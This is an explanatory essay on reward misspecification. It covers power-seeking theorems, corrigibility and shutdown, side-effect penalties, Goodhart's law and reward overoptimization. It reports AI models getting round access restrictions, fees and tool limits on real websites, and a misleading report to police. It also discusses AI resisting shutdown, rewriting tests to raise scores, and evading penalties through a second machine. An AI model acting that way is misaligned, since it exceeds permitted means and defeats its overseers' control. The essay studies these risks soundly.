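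The outcome of the story depends on how strongly the Pump favours one future over another. Suppose firefighters would bring her out in one future in ten, while an explosion would throw her clear in one in a billion. If the Pump's setting favoured the explosion over the rescue by a factor of a thousand, there would still be 100,000 rescues for every explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the setting favours it by a factor of more than 100 million. The essay's argument therefore applies better to unlimited optimisation than to every use of an imperfect wish, and Goldilocks' Law makes the same allowance.

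### Whether language models changed the problem

One reply is that nobody has to write out human morality by hand. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel points out that people already train systems to do things they can't specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters, and asks why human preferences should be different.

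Large language models made this reply much stronger. Before anyone gives them a task, developers train them to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it about what people want, regret and forbid. The limit in Theorem 1 applies to all the information a reward contains about people's wishes, whatever its source, including what a model has learned from text. A reward that uses such a model could therefore contain far more information than its designers typed. The model could also supply much of the list that Theorem 2 assumes, since it already has usable concepts of being alive and being free.

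Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, turned this into a challenge to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group associated with Yudkowsky. MIRI's writers had described a *value identification* problem, which Barnett understands as specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to solving it about as well as an ordinary person could, because it gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Above all, people could read and use its judgements, which they could not do with a system that understood human values but stayed silent or lied.

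Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying a good objective and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than expected. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied, in a note added to his essay in May 2024, that he had never argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values. The essay is about how complex those values are, and so how much information has to go into what an AI *wants*. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had likewise recalled people arguing that an AI could learn about values by reading, and that the hard part would be making it care about them.

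Barnett has a good case on the history. He quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares gave the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its owner told it to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things its owner cared about. He also treated designing the objective and connecting the AI to it as separate tasks. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for that understanding to help. Rob Bensinger, one of the people at MIRI Barnett was challenging, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict such language ability so early.

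The timing matters in practice because designers can now consult a model that understands their wishes while it is still too weak to resist them. But this doesn't settle how much information a powerful system's goal must contain. With a good scoring function available, the goal could be as short as "maximise this function's output." The function has to run on a physical machine, however, and a system with this goal has the same choice as Cohen's agent with the magic box, which could improve the world or put a piece of paper in front of the camera.

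### Knowing, scoring and caring

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different abilities as the same. One is *knowing* what people want, which means being able to answer questions about it correctly. There is strong evidence that language models can do this for the situations people usually ask about, and it counts heavily against any claim that machines must remain ignorant of common sense.

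Reliably *scoring* outcomes for an optimiser is harder, because the optimiser will look for plans that the model overrates, as it would with any imperfect reward. Barnett set his standard at ordinary human judgement, and he defends that as fair because Yudkowsky's essay is about the judgements "you would make". An ordinary person would reject the explosion if someone described it plainly. But the same person, or a model with equally good judgement, might approve a long, persuasive plan with a flaw hundreds of pages in.

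Human behaviour also reveals some preferences better than others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) asks what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret over past choices approaches zero, then in general the observer can infer the learner's preferred action in each situation but not how the learner ranks the others. The observer can infer more if the learner chooses actions more often the better they are, but the accuracy then depends on how often the learner visits each situation. Residents rarely choose between unfamiliar disasters, so their behaviour provides the least evidence about the outcomes a powerful optimiser is most likely to make available.

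*Being moved* by what people want means acting on it. A year after his essay, Barnett restated his main point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, unlike the literal-minded machines of the older stories. This is better evidence than a correct answer to a moral question because it concerns what a system does. But it comes from systems that people could still check and correct, and it doesn't show why the systems behave this way. A con artist may judge moral questions correctly, and know exactly what a victim wants, without being moved by it.

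### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a system should treat a reward as evidence of what its designer meant. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, so her reward never mentions lava. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive straight into lava.

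The robot should instead ask why Alice chose this reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

Here T is how well a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment would score on the true reward, and β (beta) is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Inverting this with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one Alice wrote. One true reward might ignore lava and another might penalise it severely, but both lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so the fact that Alice didn't mention lava isn't evidence for either.

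Suppose the lake authority tested its reward on a simulated lake without a drinking-water intake, and the real lake has one. The system can dose the water beside the intake or somewhere less convenient:

| Plan | Value if the intake doesn't matter | Value if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dose beside the intake | 10 | −100 |
| Dose elsewhere | 8 | 8 |

A system that takes the reward literally uses the first column, so it doses beside the intake. A system that considers both readings equally likely expects −45 from that plan, so it chooses the other plan.

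The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward Alice could have written. One approximation treats her reward as a number of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, with a larger number for a better designer. In simulations, robots that combined this kind of inference with cautious planning did much better than robots that took the reward literally. They also coped when two sensors that had always matched began to give different readings, so that some squares registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one looked for a target that registered on both sensors. In some of the tests, the robot had no indicator for lava, only raw readings unlike any from training.

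The method stops the robot from treating what Alice left out as unimportant, but it doesn't add information about what she wants. Theorem 1 still covers an agent that simply maximises its best estimate of the true reward, because the proof replaces the proxy with the best estimate given that proxy and shows that the limit still applies. Caution helps more, because a cautious agent can stay with familiar behaviour or ask. But a very capable system's most valuable plans will be unfamiliar, and a system that avoids everything its designers never tested may do little that they couldn't do themselves.

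The system also needs a set of possible true rewards that includes the right one, and a correct account of what its designers had in mind. Researchers can supply both for a robot on a grid, but a pretrained model may be the only practical source of them when the goal is what the officials hope for in the valley.

### Written principles and model graders

Developers now often use language models as part of the reward. They write principles, such as being honest or avoiding harm, and give them to a *model grader* along with a task and a system's response. The grader scores the response or chooses the better of two. Developers can use these judgements directly as rewards or train a separate reward model to predict them. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022.

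The principles may be only a few pages long, far below half a megabyte, but their length is a poor measure of the information in the reward. The short phrase "Protect the residents' livelihoods" relies on everything the grader has learned about farming, debt and what people resent. Marklund and colleagues therefore count a reward derived from written principles or human feedback as one their theorems can cover, if it is fixed and depends only on outcomes. Principles don't have to meet either condition. An instruction not to deceive the residents applies to the system's actions as well as the result, and developers can revise a principle when a case turns out badly.

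A grader, like the judge who saw only camera images, can judge only what it receives, which may be a progress report that the lake system wrote itself. Training against a grader also rewards any response that exploits its mistakes, including a confident explanation of a bad plan. A grader that performs well on ordinary responses may therefore perform worse on the ones that training produces.

Graders informally do some of what inverse reward design does with probabilities. If the officials' principles never mention the drinking-water intake, a good grader will probably still penalise a plan to dose the water beside it, because it can use general knowledge of what intakes are for. But inverse reward design keeps both readings of the officials' silence and shows how much the plan's value differs between them. A grader that returns a single score can give an 8 both to a plan that is safe on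 every reading and to one that is excellent on most readings but lethal on the rest.

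## Why the route to the state matters

Suppose the officials manage to describe the valley they want on day 365 correctly and in full. The water is clear, the fish are alive, the farms cover their costs, and the residents decide what happens to the lake. A system with this goal could still govern the valley by itself from day 30 to day 360. It could close the residents' council, move families out of the dredgers' way, lock the officials out of the control room, and hand everything back on the last morning. Under a reward that depends only on day 365, this plan would earn the full score, minus anything it loses because people remember and are angry.

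### Ending up in control and staying in control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates preferences about future states from all other preferences. Preferences about future states concern how the world will be after a person finishes acting, or long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.

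Byrnes compares two goals that sound almost the same. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" is about a future state, so a system can achieve it by taking control from humans now and returning it much later. "The humans will remain in control" rules that out.

Byrnes uses the distinction to think about *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible system doesn't disable its off switch, repairs the switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to get anyone to press it. Researchers in the 2010s looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour, and he regards the problem as unsolved. He doubts that any function of future states alone could do it. A commenter pointed out that some of the earlier attempts had scored whole histories, so letting the reward depend on the route was not enough by itself.

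Byrnes proposes a system that scores many plans both on how well they fit a goal about the future, such as "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips", and on how well they fit "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the best plan. The method of combining the scores can change which plan it picks. Suppose one plan for the lake scores 10 for clean water and 5 for the residents' control, while another scores 6 and 8. A simple average favours the first plan, by 7.5 to 7, even though it gives the residents less control. If the officials require at least 7 for control, the system picks the second.

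### Objections to scoring control

In the discussion, Byrnes tried writing out a person's preferences about the off switch. In the best outcome, the person doesn't press it; in the next best, they press it and the AI turns off; in the worst, they press it and the AI stays on. A commenter replied that an AI with this ranking has a reason to stop the person from pressing the switch, by persuasion or by force. The ranking only requires pressing and turning off to happen together, while the person wants the pressing to *cause* the turning off. On this view, control depends on what would happen if the person chose differently, so it is counterfactual, like Skalse and Abate's modal tasks.

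Byrnes answered that a ranking of whole histories could put those in which the AI manipulates people low, and that the concept he has in mind already includes causes and counterfactuals. This meets the objection but relies mostly on the concept. He expects an AI to learn the concept from books and videos, much as people do, and accepts that nobody knows how to make it reliable in situations where its usual meaning breaks down.

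Another commenter questioned the distinction itself, because a future state contains records of the past. If someone writes every event in a logbook, a preference about the logbook's final contents is also a preference about the route. Byrnes replied that a system able to alter the logbook would alter it, and that if nobody could alter it, scoring the logbook would amount to scoring the history. Similarly, if the only penalty for closing the residents' council is their anger on day 365, the lake system can avoid the penalty by leaving the council open or by making sure that nobody finds out why it closed.

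Such a system might also struggle to compete with one that has preferences only about the future. Byrnes thinks it could still invent things, make long plans and improve its own code, and he points out that people have both kinds of preference and managed to invent rocket engines. He concedes that a system with no concern for human control would produce more paperclips. But he regards this as a fact about the world rather than a flaw in the design, since any goal that includes human welfare has the same handicap. For example, an AI that cares about people can't remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines rusting. This is a good reply to the charge that the design is incapable, but it doesn't help an authority whose neighbours run a system with no concern for human control.

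### A system that only wants what people want

The officials might hope to avoid all this by giving the system the single goal of doing whatever they want, and letting it work out what that is. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this idea between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. In the centre's *assistance games*, an AI tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. If the person reaches for the off switch, the AI learns that its current plan is probably wrong.

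Suppose the lake system has narrowed what the residents want to two possibilities, a lake for fishing or a lake for swimming, and each lake is worthless to people who want the other. If the system guesses, it gets half the possible value on average. Letting the officials switch it off is better if they would then achieve more than half by themselves. With a million possibilities instead of two, guessing is worth almost nothing, so the case for accepting shutdown looks very strong.

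MIRI objects that the system can instead refuse to be switched off, find out which lake the residents want, and then build it. This is better than either guessing or accepting shutdown. It would be harmless if the system's method for working out people's wishes were perfect, but if the method is slightly wrong, the system becomes certain of the wrong answer and people can no longer stop it.

Russell replied that the AI would still let people switch it off, because its beliefs start out broad and converge only gradually. He also thinks that specifying a method for learning preferences is real progress, just as writing a square-root algorithm is better than guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agreed that it is progress but said that it does nothing to make the system accept shutdown. A system that can learn only by watching residents make free choices loses information when it overrides them, but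 one that can find out everything it needs in an afternoon loses very little.

### Why different goals favour the same means

Refusing to be switched off helps the system equally whether it is building a fishing lake or a swimming lake. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gathering resources and improving one's own abilities. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are forms of power. A description of a clean lake mentions none of them, so someone checking the description wouldn't anticipate them.

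Alex Turner led one of several attempts to turn this idea into a theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with an environment that has a finite number of states and fixed rules but no reward function, then examines which actions would be best under most of the reward functions that someone could add.

In the main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state it can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with two spots. The agent can stay in the first spot forever, but from the second it can only go back to the first. The right exit leads to a similar room where it can stay in either spot forever. Once the agent enters either room, it can't return to the junction.

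Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the highest expected return starting from s, and the average is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

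If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The permanent spot on the left has a power of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

Here, "most reward functions" refers to a count of the distinct functions produced by shuffling one reward function's rewards among the states. The count compares how many make going left strictly better with how many make going right strictly better. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything in the left-hand room, plus one more place to stay. So whenever a function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards between the rooms gives a function that makes right strictly better. Right is therefore strictly better for at least as many functions as left,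 whichever function the shuffling started from.

The more ways the lake system can end up running, the smaller the share of reward assignments that make being switched off the best ending. Suppose it can end up switched off, running beside a clear lake, or running beside a green one, and each ending is permanent. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these endings. Being off is best in two of them, and some way of running is best in the other four. If there were 99 ways to keep running, and rewards of 1 to 100, being off would be best in one assignment in a hundred.

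Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their average reward over an endless future tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where it is permanent. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, staying alive is best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score. But gaining power isn't always best. In another example, one road keeps three endings within reach, while a second leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, yet it is the better choice for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest the second road reaches the best ending sooner.

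### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems rarely find the best policy and usually see only part of the world. The claim that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Designers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states, although Turner and colleagues suspect it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids bad incentives. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

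In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that a means can be useful without an agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't establish this, since an agent might want options in order to save the whales.

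Thorstad also challenges the counting with an example that replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will choose. The example shows how much the result depends on how someone divides the world into states, though it doesn't refute the theorem. Unlike a system that is off, however, an agent in Dreamland can still make choices, such as which sheep to count.

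Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled rewards don't tell us how a particular agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values favour a crime, but he was never likely to have those values. He expects that an AI that learns about morality from reasonably good training is also unlikely to have them. As evidence that such learning is possible, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. But a model can know the right answer without acting on it, so this evidence has the same limitation as Barnett's evidence from GPT-4.

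The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the vote as a forecast of what training produces. It matters less to officials who already have a particular reward, because they can work out directly what it favours. Suppose the lake has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard if the system keeps running and a 60 per cent chance if the staff take over. A reward of 1 for meeting the standard and 0 otherwise then favours keeping the system running, and the officials can see this without counting other reward functions.

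In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that if an agent's desires are random, rationality gives it some bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

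Gallow argues in part that, with random desires, any two particular courses of action are equally likely to be the better one. Systems with different random desires may still have a strong tendency to take the same first step. Suppose a system has ten complete plans for the lake, each equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with buying a barge. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the best plan starts with the barge. The dispute is therefore partly about which real goals have a common first step, and we can't settle that by reasoning about random desires.

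Tarsney defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that we can't always use it to predict behaviour. Options often can't be ranked by power until the agent's goals are specified. For example, a barge lets the lake system dredge and a legal permit lets it close farms, but neither gives it everything the other does. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that option includes almost all the others.

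### Charging for side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding everything else still required someone to specify everything else. *Side-effect penalties* are meant to avoid this by reducing the reward whenever an action changes what is possible. The standard example is a robot that can cross a room faster by knocking over a vase, and whose reward doesn't account for the vase. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies would tend not to break the vase immediately anyway, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But a reward for speed is one of the exceptions.

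*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises actions that put states out of reach. In one version, the penalty for an action is

D = (1/N) Σ max(0, B(s) − A(s))

The sum runs over all N states. A(s) is how easily the agent can reach state s after the action, and B(s) is how easily it could have reached s after doing nothing. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus β × D, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot can stand in five places with the vase either whole or broken, making ten states. Breaking the vase makes five of them permanently unreachable, so D is 0.5. If the shortcut adds 0.2 to the reward by saving time, the robot will go round the vase when β is above 0.4.

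This penalty covers only losses, so it wouldn't discourage a system from disabling its off switch, which keeps more states within reach. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, penalises gains as well. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which can even be random, and the system receives

R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

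Qᵢ is the highest expected return the system could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, or after doing nothing. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and the published version also includes a scaling factor. If doing nothing would let the officials switch the system off, resisting them greatly changes what the system could achieve, so the penalty is large.

Suppose the lake system has two auxiliary goals, to preserve reeds and to move as much water as possible:

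| Action | Reward | Attainable for reeds | Attainable for moving water | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the pumps | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Dig out the reeds | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Take over the region's power supply | 12 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

With λ at 0, the system takes over the power supply. With λ at 1, running the pumps has a value of 2 and both drastic plans have negative values. Above 3, running the pumps also has a negative value, so the system does nothing. Any λ between about 0.31 and 3 gives a sensible result here, but the officials would have to find that range without knowing the values in the table.

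A strong penalty can block useful work because it measures the size of a change, not whether people welcome it. Permanently removing the phosphorus from the lake bed makes thousands of polluted states unreachable, and relative reachability counts the loss of each one as much as the loss of a state with living fish. The officials could give the states different weights, but choosing the weights would require the judgement that the penalty was supposed to replace.

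Systems can also game the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the penalty applies to every difference from the world in which the robot never acted, the rescued vase counts as a side effect, so the robot can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive, but it can miss harms that the system has already set in motion. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong found a loophole in attainable utility preservation. The system could build a second machine that pursues its goal without any penalty and keeps the first system's abilities close to what they would have been if it had done nothing.

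### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a recent case of bad means that involved no takeover or elaborate plan. Claude models were acting on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own page-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

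The fee is the clearest example of why the route matters. If a task's score depends only on whether the data arrives, a model that gets around the fee scores better than one that stops and reports the obstacle. A model doesn't have to be a powerful optimiser to find a link-shortening service, so a gap between the task and the permitted means can cause trouble even when optimisation is weak.

The cases don't establish that Claude was searching for the highest-scoring plan, or that any particular reward taught it to act this way. A model could also work around restrictions because it learned from people who do, or because it didn't recognise them as prohibitions. The cases aren't good evidence for instrumental convergence, since the workarounds helped with the task at hand and gave the models no lasting power. One case hardly looks like optimisation. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended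 actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank.

After the more serious incidents of the summer, Anthropic added a control that checks the route directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that labels what a model is doing) that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, after the website cases, the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents models from submitting real forms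 during those evaluations, but it also prevents evaluators from seeing how the models behave on the live web.

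## What changes as optimisation pressure rises

One badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a search through every possible plan for the lake. A search through only ten plans would probably miss it, and would usually find a better-than-average plan even with a mediocre reward function.

### Merit and error in a high score

Write a plan's proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the error in its score. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one plan in 430 then scores 4 or more. A plan that scores exactly 4 has an expected true value of 2, because merit and error vary by the same amount and so contribute equally, on average, to a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both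 averages are 0, it is

E(V given U = u) = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value, a plan that scores 4 has an expected value of only 0.8. The officials get less than the score promised, but a higher score still means a better plan on average, so searching harder does no harm.

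This changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A sensor that occasionally multiplies its reading by a thousand might produce such errors. The table compares a normal error with one that follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a very heavy tail:

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
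|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

If the error is normally distributed, a plan that scores 10 most likely has a true value near 5 and an error near 5, because a true value or an error of 10 would be far rarer. If the error is heavy-tailed, an ordinary plan with an error near 10 is much more common than a plan with a true value of 5. A very high score is then mostly evidence of a scoring mistake, and the expected true value falls towards 0, the average for all plans.

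### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law by the source of the error X.

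In the *regressional* version, X is noise, so selecting for high scores selects for lucky errors as well as real merit. In the *extremal* version, a relationship that holds among ordinary plans breaks down among unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score long answers higher because they were better in its training data, and keeps doing so when extra length no longer helps. The lake whose water became clearer while the farmers became worse off is another case.

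The *causal* version concerns correlations that don't hold under intervention. Herons gather at healthy lakes, so a heron count might predict water quality quite well, but releasing herons won't clean the water. In the *adversarial* version, the system deliberately produces the error, for example by moving the buoys. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. By 2026, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, listed rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways AI agents raise their scores.

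### How selective a search can be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value across all plans, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller top fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, the smallest share of top-ranked plans that can be selected safely is about half. With 0.99 it is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, selection can be far stricter. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 then remains informative until the search reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion plans.

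Errors that depend on the true value can be worse than either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where the average error is zero at every level of true value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst plans. Stronger selection then favours worse and worse plans, with no lower limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found a case where a lighter tail does more damage. The true value in their example has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors are more likely when it is low. As the cutoff for the proxy score rises, the expected true value falls towards 0. Doubling a high cutoff divides the expected true value by about 4 for one of their heavy-tailed errors and by about 16 for another with a lighter tail. The shape of the tail therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of strong selection.

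Developers of language models usually try to limit selection with a *KL penalty*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a reward model to people's choices between responses and then train the language model to score highly on it. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model's behaviour and its behaviour before this training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty fails to rule out useless policies when the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

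Suppose the chance that an ordinary response scores above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave as before 99 per cent of the time and give a response scoring above 1,000 in the other 1 per cent. This would add about 10 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A second policy that gives a response scoring above a million once in 100,000 times would gain about as much, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. No KL penalty of fixed strength excludes all such policies, because rarer and larger errors can always produce the same gain with less divergence. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, each policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

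The true value in this result ends up no higher than before training, but it need not collapse, despite the paper's title. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

They tested two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and none clearly showed a heavy tail. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing useful for gaming the reward. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, so a heavy tail might still exist at higher scores.

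Researchers had already seen true performance fall, and light tails don't explain why. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors and all other plans have none. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and neither the errors nor the true values have heavy tails. The highest scores still go to mediocre plans, because only those plans have errors.

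### Watching performance turn down

Gao and colleagues measured the fall in 2022, on models that are now very old. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

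They used two methods. *Best-of-n* generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it turns down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 responses. It falls back to 0 when d is 4, or the best of about 24 million. The proxy score kept rising in the experiments, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then also fit results for n up to 60,000.

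Larger proxies had a smaller β, so performance peaked later and higher. In the example, halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to d = 4. More data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

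The gold model doesn't capture the further gap between the responses people choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

These curves are smooth, so a developer could hope to anticipate the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the change can also be sudden. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game, and made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. True reward fell with five of the flawed rewards, and with four of those five it fell sharply once the agent passed a certain size.

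In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars join a motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because some people never got onto the motorway. Watching the smaller agents would not have revealed this strategy. Greater capability did not always make the outcome worse. In the video game, among agents rewarded for surviving while firing few shots, larger ones mostly earned more points than smaller ones because they flew better and passed more checkpoints.

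### More data, and errors that averages hide

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 log m). If everything in the data is relevant to the task, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37 per cent. The rule also suggests that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit wastes data, and a higher one risks optimising errors.

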